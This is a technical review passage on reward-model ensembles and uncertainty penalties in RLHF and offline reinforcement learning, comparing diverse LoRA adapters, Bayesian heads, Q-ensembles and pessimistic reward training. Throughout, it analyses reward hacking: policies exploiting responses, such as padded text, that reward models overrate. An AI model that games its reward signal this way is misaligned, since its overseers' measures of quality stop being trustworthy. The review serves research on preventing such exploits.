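The closest direct evidence comes from *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, a preprint by Zhai, Zhang and colleagues posted around the turn of 2024. Its diversity term acts on the ensemble members' weights instead of their outputs.

### Five adapters with different weights

Zhai and colleagues built each ensemble from five low-rank adapters on one pretrained network. For TL;DR summaries, the reward model was a version of Meta's OPT language model with about 350 million parameters, and the policy was a version with 1.3 billion. For Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, both were based on Llama2-7B. The adapters had 4.53% as many trainable weights as the smaller OPT model and 1.25% as many as Llama2-7B. The gold scores came from public reward models, one from CarperAI for the summaries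 and Stanford's SteamSHP for the conversations.

In outline, the ensemble minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\bar r(x,y^+) - \bar r(x,y^-)\big)\big] - \gamma\,\lVert W\rVert_*,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the five scores, $W$ is a matrix made by joining the adapters' matrices together, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the diversity term. The nuclear norm $\lVert W\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $W$, which measure how far the matrix stretches space in each of a set of perpendicular directions. For a given overall size, the norm is largest when the stretching is spread evenly over many directions. If $W$ has two rows of length 1, its nuclear norm is 1.41 when the rows are identical and 2 when they are perpendicular.

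The policy then maximizes the mean score minus $\lambda$ times the ensemble's uncertainty, with the usual KL penalty. The method uses little memory, but Zhai and colleagues note that computing the nuclear norm takes extra time.

### Why different weights may not give different scores

The nuclear norm depends only on the weights, so it does not measure whether two adapters score responses differently. Suppose the network has two internal features that both track response length. If one adapter reads the first feature and another reads the second, their weights are perpendicular, but they give every response the same score. If the two features track quality and length instead, perpendicular weights produce the separated members of the earlier worked example, but the term rewards this arrangement by the same amount as the first.

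The adapters may also have little room to become more nearly perpendicular. One of the two matrices in each adapter normally starts with random values, and random directions in thousands of dimensions are already almost perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama2-7B, the typical cosine between two such directions is about 1/64, so the nuclear norm of two rows is within 0.01% of its maximum for their length. The norm of these matrices can then grow appreciably only if the rows get longer, and an adapter can lengthen them without changing its scores. The argument is weaker for the adapters' other matrices, which normally start at zero, so their directions come entirely from training.

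Applying the preference loss to the mean score creates another problem, since this is the fully joint training in which Jeffares and colleagues found learner collusion. If the members are linear heads on a frozen network, every head receives the same gradient, so the differences between heads remain those set by their random initial weights, and their disagreement about a response would not depend on the preference data. Adapters need not all change in the same way, because each passes the shared signal through different weights, but that signal still contains no information about an individual adapter's mistakes.

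*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained an ensemble in the more usual way. The researchers partly trained one Gemma-2B reward model, attached nine more heads, froze the network and minimized the sum of ten separate losses, with no diversity term. Each head must therefore fit the comparisons by itself. A linear head's separate loss has no local minima to get stuck in, so longer training brings the heads together in every direction that the comparisons constrain. Differences survive mainly in the other directions, where disagreement is a useful warning. Separate losses would therefore be a safer base for adding a diversity term to a reward ensemble than a loss on the mean.

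### Accuracy and calibration

Zhai and colleagues compared the diverse adapters with plain ones and with a single, fully fine-tuned reward model. Accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher.

| Base model | Training method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, about 350 million parameters | Full fine-tuning, single model | 0.694 | 0.485 |
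| | Plain adapter ensemble | 0.697 | 0.480 |
| | Diverse adapter ensemble | 0.697 | 0.481 |
| Llama2-7B | Full fine-tuning, single model | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| | Plain adapter ensemble | 0.710 | 0.496 |
| | Diverse adapter ensemble | 0.720 | 0.485 |

On the small model, the diversity term made practically no difference. On Llama2-7B, switching from a single model to plain adapters raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and adding the diversity term raised it by one more. The table gives no error bars. With 2,000 test comparisons, an accuracy of 0.71 would have a standard error of about one point, although comparing two ensembles on the same pairs cancels some of that noise. The result at least suggests that the term did not make the ensemble less accurate, which was a reasonable fear given Abe and colleagues' findings on large image classifiers.

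The calibration error asks whether a reward model's probabilities match how often it is right. It sorts the test comparisons into bins $B_m$, 15 in this case, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over all $n$ comparisons:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

If a model is right in 70% of the comparisons where it gives a probability of 0.9, that bin has a gap of 0.2.

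Before computing the error, Zhai and colleagues rescaled each model's scores so that the largest margin in the test set corresponded to a probability of 0.99, because different reward models use different scales. But a model's scale determines its probabilities, so a calibration test should include it. The rescaling also lets one extreme comparison determine the confidence of all the others. If the largest margin is 5, a margin of 1 becomes a probability of 0.71. If a single odd pair has a margin of 20, the same margin of 1 becomes 0.56.

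The errors are also puzzlingly large. A model with an accuracy of 0.72 would have a calibration error of 0.22 if it always reported a confidence of 0.5, and 0.27 if it always reported 0.99. Under the usual definition, an error near 0.5 would require a strange pattern, such as predictions with confidence near 0.5 being nearly always right while near-certain predictions were no better than chance. The figures may still be useful for ranking the three methods, but they are hard to interpret as ordinary calibration errors.

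Even a flawless calibration measure would reveal little about disagreement among ensemble members, because it tests the probability implied by their average scores. Two ensembles can have the same averages but quite different spreads. The policy experiments are more relevant because they track the spread.

### Disagreement as the policy moves away

Zhai and colleagues trained one policy on the plain ensemble's mean score and another on the diverse ensemble's, with no uncertainty penalty, and measured each ensemble's disagreement as its policy moved away from the starting point. The plain ensemble's disagreement rose quickly as the KL divergence went from 0 to 50. That made it hard to distinguish responses with high gold scores from those of overoptimized policies, which had divergences of roughly 50 to 100. The diverse ensemble's disagreement rose gradually throughout training.

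A gradual rise works better for a penalty, because a penalty can reorder responses only if disagreement is higher on the bad ones. The important difference between the two ensembles is therefore where their members disagree. The result does not show a larger spread overall.

Plain ensembles seem to have trouble grading responses this finely. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained two reward models with different seeds on labels from a gold model. On ordinary samples from the initial policy, the two models' disagreement had a correlation of only -0.05 with the gold score. The researchers also trained a second generator to find adversarial responses. These had similar scores from the first reward model, so a difference in score could not explain a difference in quality. From both sets of responses together, the researchers concluded that high disagreement was a useful sign of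 poor quality, but low disagreement was a weak guide to quality. They suggest using disagreement to find adversarial examples, and think that penalizing it directly may add noise to training. A diversity term that made moderate disagreement informative would answer their objection.

The curves in the adapter experiment are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Each ensemble scored responses from the policy trained on it, and two policies at the same KL divergence can write very different responses. The plain ensemble's policy may have reached strange text sooner, in which case its disagreement should have risen sooner. A cleaner test would have both ensembles score one fixed set of responses with known gold scores and compare how well each ensemble's disagreement separates overrated responses from good ones. KL divergences of 50 to 100 are also far beyond what best-of-n reached in Gao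 and colleagues' experiments.

### The comparison that is missing

A policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score still overoptimized significantly on the summaries, over four seeds. When Zhai and colleagues added the uncertainty penalty, disagreement stayed within a moderate range and the overoptimization disappeared. In the length example, separating the members also helped only in combination with a penalty.

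The complete method also achieved much higher gold scores than ordinary reinforcement learning on both tasks, with a smaller KL divergence on the summaries. But the ordinary method used one fully fine-tuned reward model, so the comparison changes the ensemble size, the use of adapters, the diversity term and the penalty all at once. The table lists the results that would be needed to separate the effects of the diversity term and the penalty.

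| Ensemble | Policy trained on the mean | Policy trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Five plain adapters | Disagreement rises quickly | No result reported |
| Five diverse adapters | Disagreement rises gradually, but the policy overoptimizes | No overoptimization |

Crediting the improvement to diversity would require a comparison with a policy trained with the same penalty on the plain adapters. The plain ensemble might have done as well, as the seed ensembles of Coste and colleagues did with a variance penalty and a small KL penalty.

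Whoever does the missing run should tune $\lambda$ separately for each ensemble and compare the best gold score each reaches. If the diverse adapters disagree twice as much as the plain ones on every response, the same $\lambda$ gives them twice the penalty, and a better result for the diverse ensemble might only show that the plain ensemble's penalty was too weak.

A later experiment, with other data and models, comes close to filling the empty cell. *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites the diverse adapters as a way to improve uncertainty estimates, but its own ensembles consist of three plain adapters. One of its baselines penalizes the variance of such an ensemble, as Coste and colleagues did. The table shows the average score from a 13-billion-parameter Llama2 judge for policies based on Gemma-7B.

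| Reward model | Test prompts | Single reward model | Plain adapters with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Helpful | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| | Harmless | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-7B | Helpful | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| | Harmless | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The penalty helped with the larger reward model without any diversity term, but it did not help with the smaller one. On helpful prompts, the policy trained with the smaller model scored below the initial model's 0.62. More diverse adapters might well have made the penalty work for the smaller ensemble, but its members may also have been too inaccurate for any penalty to work.

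Sun and colleagues' own method uses the disagreement to help choose which responses to relabel. It takes the half of the policy's responses with the highest variance, then keeps the half of those with the most influence on policy training. GPT-4 or people score these responses, the reward models learn from the scores, and a new policy trains on the updated ensemble. With Gemma-2B this raised the helpful score to 0.83, compared with 0.69 when the researchers relabelled a random quarter of the responses. Both selection steps contributed to the gain. The result is more encouraging than the one Gleave and Irving got when they used disagreement to choose comparisons, perhaps because these responses came from a policy that had already been optimized. The new scores also supply the outside evidence of quality that Afrin and Shihab showed to be necessary. Repelled members might pick out better responses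 to relabel, but Sun and colleagues did not vary their ensemble's diversity.

### A wider comparison of uncertainty estimates

The broadest recent comparison, *RewardUQ*, contains no method that pushes ensemble members apart. But it shows how much other choices matter, and therefore how large an effect a diversity term would need to stand out. The researchers trained four kinds of reward model on three preference data sets, of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench.

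| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on frozen features | 32 billion |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 low-rank adapters, each with its own head | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random masks that switch off some of a tuned model's features | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | A formula for the posterior spread of one linear head | 32 billion |

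Each method gives a response a score and an uncertainty $u$, which together define an interval around the score. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. For example, suppose the scores are 2 and 1 and the intervals extend $2u$ each way. With $u = 0.2$, the intervals run from 1.6 to 2.4 and from 0.6 to 1.4, so the prediction is confident. With $u = 0.3$, the intervals overlap, so it is not.

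The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and subtracts confident mistakes. If $A$ is the model's accuracy, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ are the shares of all comparisons that it gets confidently right and confidently wrong, the ranking score is

$$\frac{C_T}{A + 0.2\,(1-A)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-A) + 0.2\,A}.$$

This score does not quite measure what matters for a disagreement penalty. A model with 80% accuracy that is confidently right on 50% of comparisons and confidently wrong on 5% scores 0.46. If extra spread reduces those confident shares to 30% and 1%, the score falls to 0.33, even though the share of confident predictions that are wrong also falls, from 9% to 3%. A developer worried about exploitation might well prefer the second model. The researchers acknowledge that their score involves such trade-offs.

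By this measure, the Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the data sets. The choice of base model often mattered more than the choice of method, though less so for the adapters and dropout, which change the network's features. Larger networks brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

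The methods differed even less in calibration. *RewardUQ* measures it without the rescaling that Zhai and colleagues used, and counts each comparison in both orders. Most methods had a calibration error below 0.1. A second measure, based on whether the observed frequencies stay within the predicted bounds, was typically below 0.04, but rose sharply once, for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. This measure penalizes only bounds that are too narrow, so an ensemble with enormous disagreement would score well, and repulsion that was too strong would go undetected.

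The Bayesian head's success is interesting for the argument about repulsion, because it obtains a posterior spread with no ensemble at all. If $z$ is the frozen network's feature vector for a response, the uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \frac{1}{\tau^2}\,I,$$

where the sum runs over the training comparisons and $\tau^2$ is the prior variance of each weight. (The exact formula gives ambiguous comparisons more weight, which *RewardUQ* omits to save computation.) The uncertainty is large when $z$ points in a direction that few comparisons covered.

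In the example where quality and length are always equal in training, the comparisons cover only the direction in which both rise together. With a prior variance of 0.5 and plenty of data, the formula gives an uncertainty of about 2 for the padded response, 1 for the concise one and 0 for the ordinary one, matching the standard deviations of the two separated members. For a linear head, a developer can therefore calculate the spread that repulsion is supposed to produce without choosing repulsion inputs or tuning a bandwidth. The calculation fails when the frozen network has merged quality and length into one feature, as does a repelled ensemble of heads. Repulsion is more useful in ensembles of adapters or full models, where no comparably simple formula exists.

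Both ensembles in *RewardUQ* are trained with a penalty intended to preserve diversity. The penalty grows as a member moves away from its own random initial weights, so members keep their initial differences except where fitting the data changes them. Unlike repulsion, it involves no interaction between members. The researchers tried several penalty strengths for each base model. For the head ensemble, the best strength was above zero for eight of the ten base models. For the adapter ensemble, they tried three strengths, all above zero, and the search never selected the strongest. This is mild evidence that preserving some diversity is useful, but not too much. However, staying near the initial weights also limits overfitting, which could explain the preference for a nonzero penalty equally well.

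## Whether penalizing disagreement restrains a policy

Zhai and colleagues did not compare the same penalty with and without a diversity term. Research in offline reinforcement learning has made this comparison, using simulated robots that learn from a fixed log of earlier behaviour. Making an ensemble more diverse without changing its size sometimes turned complete failure into expert performance, but sometimes stopped the policy from improving on poor data.

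### Diverse Q-functions in offline reinforcement learning

An offline policy learns from a fixed log of past actions and cannot try new ones. It relies on a Q-function, a network that estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. The estimate may be much too high for actions missing from the log. No new experience corrects it, so training steers the policy towards those actions. A language model trained against a fixed reward model faces much the same problem.

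An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, trained $N$ Q-functions and valued each action at the lowest of their estimates. If the estimates follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected minimum is roughly $m - c_N s$. By their formula, $c_N$ is about 1.2 for five members, 2.3 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. Taking the minimum therefore penalizes disagreement, with a weight that grows slowly with ensemble size.

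The next table shows results for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Every run used the minimum of 50 Q-functions, and only the weight of the diversity term changed. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert one.

| Source of the log | No diversity term | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Mediocre policy | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
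| Training history of the mediocre policy | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| Mediocre and expert policies | 46.9 | 110.7 | 109.8 |
| Expert policy | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |
| Training history of the expert policy | 105.6 | 105.4 | 106.3 |

Diversity helped most when the log came from a single competent policy and so covered a narrow range of actions. It did not help on the training histories, where even plain ensembles of five or fewer members did well. It reduced performance on the random log, because good behaviour requires actions unlike most of those recorded there.

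Plain ensembles could usually match diverse ones by using more members, so diversity mostly reduced the ensemble size needed and seldom raised the best achievable score. Across 18 logs from three robots, the diverse ensembles averaged 85.2 and the plain ones 84.5, with the size tuned separately for each. The diverse version used 50 members for the hopper where the plain one used 200 to 500, and 10 for a two-legged walker where the plain one used 20 to 100. For the third robot, both used 10. The clearest exception was a robotic hand learning to handle a pen from only 5,000 recorded steps. The diverse ensemble scored 52.1 and the plain one 9.5, even though the researchers tried plain ensembles of up to 200 members. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the need for a large ensemble as the drawback of taking the minimum over a plain one.

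### Why members with similar slopes give a weak warning

An and colleagues traced the failures to the slopes of the Q-functions. Suppose all members agree on the value of a logged action $a$, and the policy moves a small distance $k$ away from it in the direction $w$. The variance of their estimates is then approximately

$$k^2\, w^\top V w,$$

where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the members' gradients with respect to the action. If the gradients nearly coincide, $V$ is close to zero. Even when they differ, there may be some direction in which all the estimates rise together.

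Suppose two ensemble members have gradients (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, -0.6). A step along the second axis raises one estimate and lowers the other, but a step along the first raises both by 0.8 per unit. The members still agree after that first-axis step, so taking the minimum imposes no penalty, whether or not the improvement is real. The policy can therefore exploit the first axis freely, as a local version of a shared error.

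The diversity term adds

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos\big(\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\, \nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)$$

to the loss on each logged state $s$ and action $a$, where $\eta$ is the weight in the table. For gradients of length 1, the total variance over all directions is $1 - \lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient, so the term works by shrinking that average. In the example the average is (0.8, 0) and the total variance is 0.36.

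The slope term is closely related to function-space repulsion, since it depends on what the members compute, not on how their weights differ. But it compares slopes instead of values, so members can agree on every logged action and still diverge on actions just outside the log. An and colleagues also tried spreading the values on the walker's expert log, but this failed badly. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation was 10.6 on logged actions and 15.1 on random ones, and the return was 368. With the slope term, the standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5, and the return was 5,236. Steger and colleagues found the same kind of failure when they applied repulsion to classifiers on the images used to train them.

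### What carries over to language reward models

The hopper results show that whether a fixed rule for combining scores works at all can depend on the ensemble's diversity. The simulator measures true performance, so the usual doubt about gold reward models does not apply. But language models differ from the hopper task in several ways that make gains this large unlikely.

Whether a disagreement penalty restrains a policy depends partly on how many directions the policy can move in. The slopes of $N$ members can differ in at most $N-1$ independent directions. The hopper's actions have three dimensions and the walker's six, so a modest ensemble can cover them all. Five linear scoring heads on 4,096 features can disagree along four directions at most, and any change to a response that avoids those four goes unpenalized. Repulsion would have to make the heads disagree about features that a policy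 is likely to exploit, such as length, which is another reason the choice of repulsion inputs matters so much.

Text is also discrete, so it can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A developer could differentiate a reward model with respect to its input embeddings, but most points near a real sentence's embeddings don't correspond to any sentence. It might work instead to compare how much each ensemble member's score changes when someone pads or reformats a response.

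The errors also have different origins. An offline log records true rewards, but a Q-function still errs because data are missing and because it is trained partly on its own estimates of future rewards, so overestimates build up. Taking the ensemble's minimum interrupts that build-up at every step. A reward model's errors do not compound this way, but they include annotators' biases, which broader data coverage would not remove.

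Training with 500 small Q-functions took only about twice as long as with the usual two and needed 5.1 gigabytes of memory. Nobody could train 500 large reward models, so a diversity method that gets the same protection from a tenth as many members would be far more useful for language models.

### Exploits that survive and good answers that don't

A disagreement penalty can fail to stop the policy from exploiting responses that every ensemble member overrates, and it can also keep the policy away from good responses just because they are unfamiliar. Adjusting the penalty weight $\lambda$ trades one failure against the other, as this invented example shows. Bold marks the response with the highest penalized score.

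| Response | True quality | Mean score | Disagreement | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit that divides the members | 0 | 4 | 2 | **4** | 2 | 0 | -8 |
| Good but unfamiliar | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 3 | **2.2** | 1.4 | -1.8 |
| Exploit that most members reward | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 | **1.6** | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

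Without a penalty, the policy learns the obvious exploit. A moderate penalty leads it to the best response, but a stronger one leads it to an exploit on which the ensemble members barely disagree. Only a very strong penalty removes both exploits, and the policy then does no better than ordinary answers. The policy learns the best response only when the penalty weight is between about 0.83 and 1.67, and a developer can't find that range from the scores alone, only by judging the resulting policies.

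Repulsion that doubled every disagreement would only halve those two limits. If it raised disagreement on the less disputed exploit from 0.2 to 1.2, the best response would win at any penalty weight from 0.83 to 2.5, making the weight much easier to tune. But if it raised disagreement on the good response from 0.8 to 2, that response would score below the first exploit at every weight.

Penalizing disagreement can easily mean penalizing correct answers, as an experiment with language models shows. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on math problems with eight judges. Each judge had one target answer per problem and gave a reward of 1 for matching it. Six, three or only one of the eight had the right target, and the policy had no information about which. The researchers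 compared ordinary training, the minimum of the eight rewards, the mean minus one standard deviation, and their own method, ROSA, which performed better than the other three.

Arithmetic explains much of the trouble with the penalties. If even one judge is wrong, the minimum score is 0 for every answer, so the policy learns nothing from it. If a share $p$ of the judges accept an answer, the mean minus one standard deviation is $p - \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is positive only when more than half accept it. When six of the eight judges are correct, the right answer scores 0.32. When only three are correct, it scores -0.11, below the 0 given to an answer that every judge rejects.

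ROSA samples several responses and, for each judge, counts only the one that judge scores highest. The policy is therefore rewarded for keeping an answer that suits each judge, whereas penalizing disagreement would make it avoid all disputed answers. ROSA's objective suits problems where someone can check several attempts afterwards, and its test on unseen competition problems counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right. With a repelled reward ensemble, the same objective would preserve a padded response for any member that scores padding highly. ROSA's judges were also fixed answer keys, so their disagreement did not grow as responses became less familiar, whereas a reward ensemble's should.

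Simulated worlds offer a more favourable test. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses a grid where reaching the goal earns 10 points and each visit to a trap square earns 4, although traps count as failures under the true objective. The method divides an action's estimated value by $1 + \lambda u$, where $u$ is the average of the disagreement among five Q-functions and the disagreement among three simulated annotators. On the largest grid, it cut trap visits over the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274.

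An ablation on the smallest grid separated measuring uncertainty from acting on it.

| What the agent used | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Neither kind of disagreement | 16.2 |
| Both kinds, measured but not used for discounting | 13.5 |
| Discount for disagreement among annotators | 9 |
| Discount for disagreement among Q-functions | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0 |

The Q-functions alone prevented about three quarters of the visits to trap squares, and the annotators helped with the rest. However, Singha gave one annotator five times as much noise on those squares as elsewhere, so the annotators' disagreement marked the traps by design. Real annotators may agree about a persuasive exploit.

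The agent's caution also seems to have hurt its performance. Its true return settled at -4.0, which is the total penalty for an episode of the maximum 40 steps at 0.1 per step. This suggests that it usually ran out of time before reaching the goal, although the paper describes it as converging on the goal. The paper also gives the remaining gap between observed and true return as 3.2, but its figures of 9.1 and -4.0 differ by 13.1. With a penalty weight below 2, the agent again visited the trap in some cases, and with a weight above 10, it explored less and got a lower return.

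Another problem with dividing reward model scores by uncertainty is that it lowers positive scores but raises negative ones towards zero, so an uncertain response at -2 could overtake a certain one at -1.5. Preference data don't determine the zero point of the scores, so adding a constant to every score could change which responses the division favours. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty avoids this.

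### Whether caution elsewhere fills the gap

A KL penalty is the usual safeguard against exploits on which the ensemble members agree, and Coste and colleagues needed a small one alongside their ensembles. The penalty relies on the assumption that responses close to the starting policy are safer to score. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this kind of caution can backfire.

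The experiment began with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained directly on preferences, under three strengths of constraint to stay close to the original model. Each version was then optimized against the plain mean of three smaller reward models, with accuracy on grade-school math as the measure of true quality. Damage was measured by adding up the periods in which reward rose faster than accuracy, both relative to their starting values. This total was 31.1 under the weakest constraint, 43.0 under the middle one and 145.8 under the strongest. The reward models' disagreement also rose with the constraint, from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09, although the most constrained model's responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data.

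If this holds up, closeness to familiar text is a poor substitute for agreement between ensemble members, and a developer would need to monitor both. But the evidence is weak. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the paper gives no error bars. The KL coefficient in the second stage also rose with the attachment strength, so the experiment varied both at once. The damage measure divides by starting values that can be close to zero, which sent one curve to about minus three million, and it then ignores negative values.

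Sahoo and colleagues' proposed explanation, that stronger attachment narrows the range of the model's outputs, is even weaker. The derivation in their appendix implies the opposite, and the measured range was almost identical in all three models. Because the policies trained on the mean score, the experiment does not show that penalizing disagreement makes reward hacking worse.

### Pessimism without a repelled ensemble

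Some methods aim for the same caution with a single reward model. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) calculates uncertainty from the features in the model's last layer. Its formula closely resembles the one for the Bayesian head in *RewardUQ*, but it sums over individual responses rather than the differences between paired ones. If every comparison is between two lists, the formula can therefore assign lists low uncertainty, even though no annotator has compared a list with ordinary prose.

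The researchers object to the extra computation that Zhai and colleagues' adapter ensemble requires, which their own method avoids. In a synthetic test, their uncertainty estimate tracked the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. Like the Bayesian head, it is a direct alternative to repelled linear heads, but it doesn't capture uncertainty about the features themselves. Repelled adapters or full models could reveal that uncertainty.

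Zhang and colleagues also propose AdvPO, which trains the policy against the single plausible reward function that is worst for its responses as a whole, compared with a set of acceptable reference answers. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each response, which in effect assumes a different worst case for each one.

In the earlier length example, the two separated members score the padded response 0 and 4, the concise one 3 and 1, and the ordinary one 1.5 each. Taking the minimum for each response gives 0, 1 and 1.5, so the policy learns to write only ordinary answers. If the policy instead maximizes its average score under whichever member rates it lower, it writes the concise answer two thirds of the time and the padded one otherwise, for an average of 2 from each member. Its true average quality rises from 1.5 to 2, but a third of its answers are worthless. Repelled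 members could supply the plausible reward functions for this second method.

Pessimistic reward training does without an uncertainty estimate. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a reward model $r$ to minimize

$$V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}(r),$$

where $V_r$ is the average score that $r$ gives a policy's responses, $\pi_r$ is best-of-$n$ selection by $r$ itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy and $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary preference loss. At each step the model picks its favourite responses, and training lowers their scores relative to the reference unless the preference data justify them. On TL;DR, best-of-$n$ with the resulting model beat human summaries 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% before. The researchers also trained a policy with PPO and no KL penalty. It moved far from its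 starting point and still performed about as well as leading methods or better.

This approach can address exploits that repulsion cannot. Long summaries that every member of an ensemble would overrate will still be among the model's highest-scoring responses, and training will lower their scores as far as the comparisons allow. But it will also lower the scores of good unfamiliar responses, because it can't distinguish them from overrated ones. The weight $\omega$ has to limit this, much as $\lambda$ does in a disagreement penalty. A developer could apply the method to each member of an ensemble and use the same high-scoring responses as repulsion inputs. Lowering all the members' scores would address the errors they share, while pushing the scores apart would show which of these responses the data leave most uncertain. It is unknown whether the two methods would help or interfere with each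 other.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* uses disagreement differently, searching for responses on which reward models disagree sharply and using them to train a better reward model. Repulsion suits this method because the search would find more such responses if the members differed in more ways. A false alarm also does less harm here, provided that people check the responses, because it takes one annotation instead of steering the policy away from a good answer throughout training. If the developer automatically labels every disputed response as bad, the reward model also learns to reject good unfamiliar answers. The search also misses any exploit that all the members reward equally.
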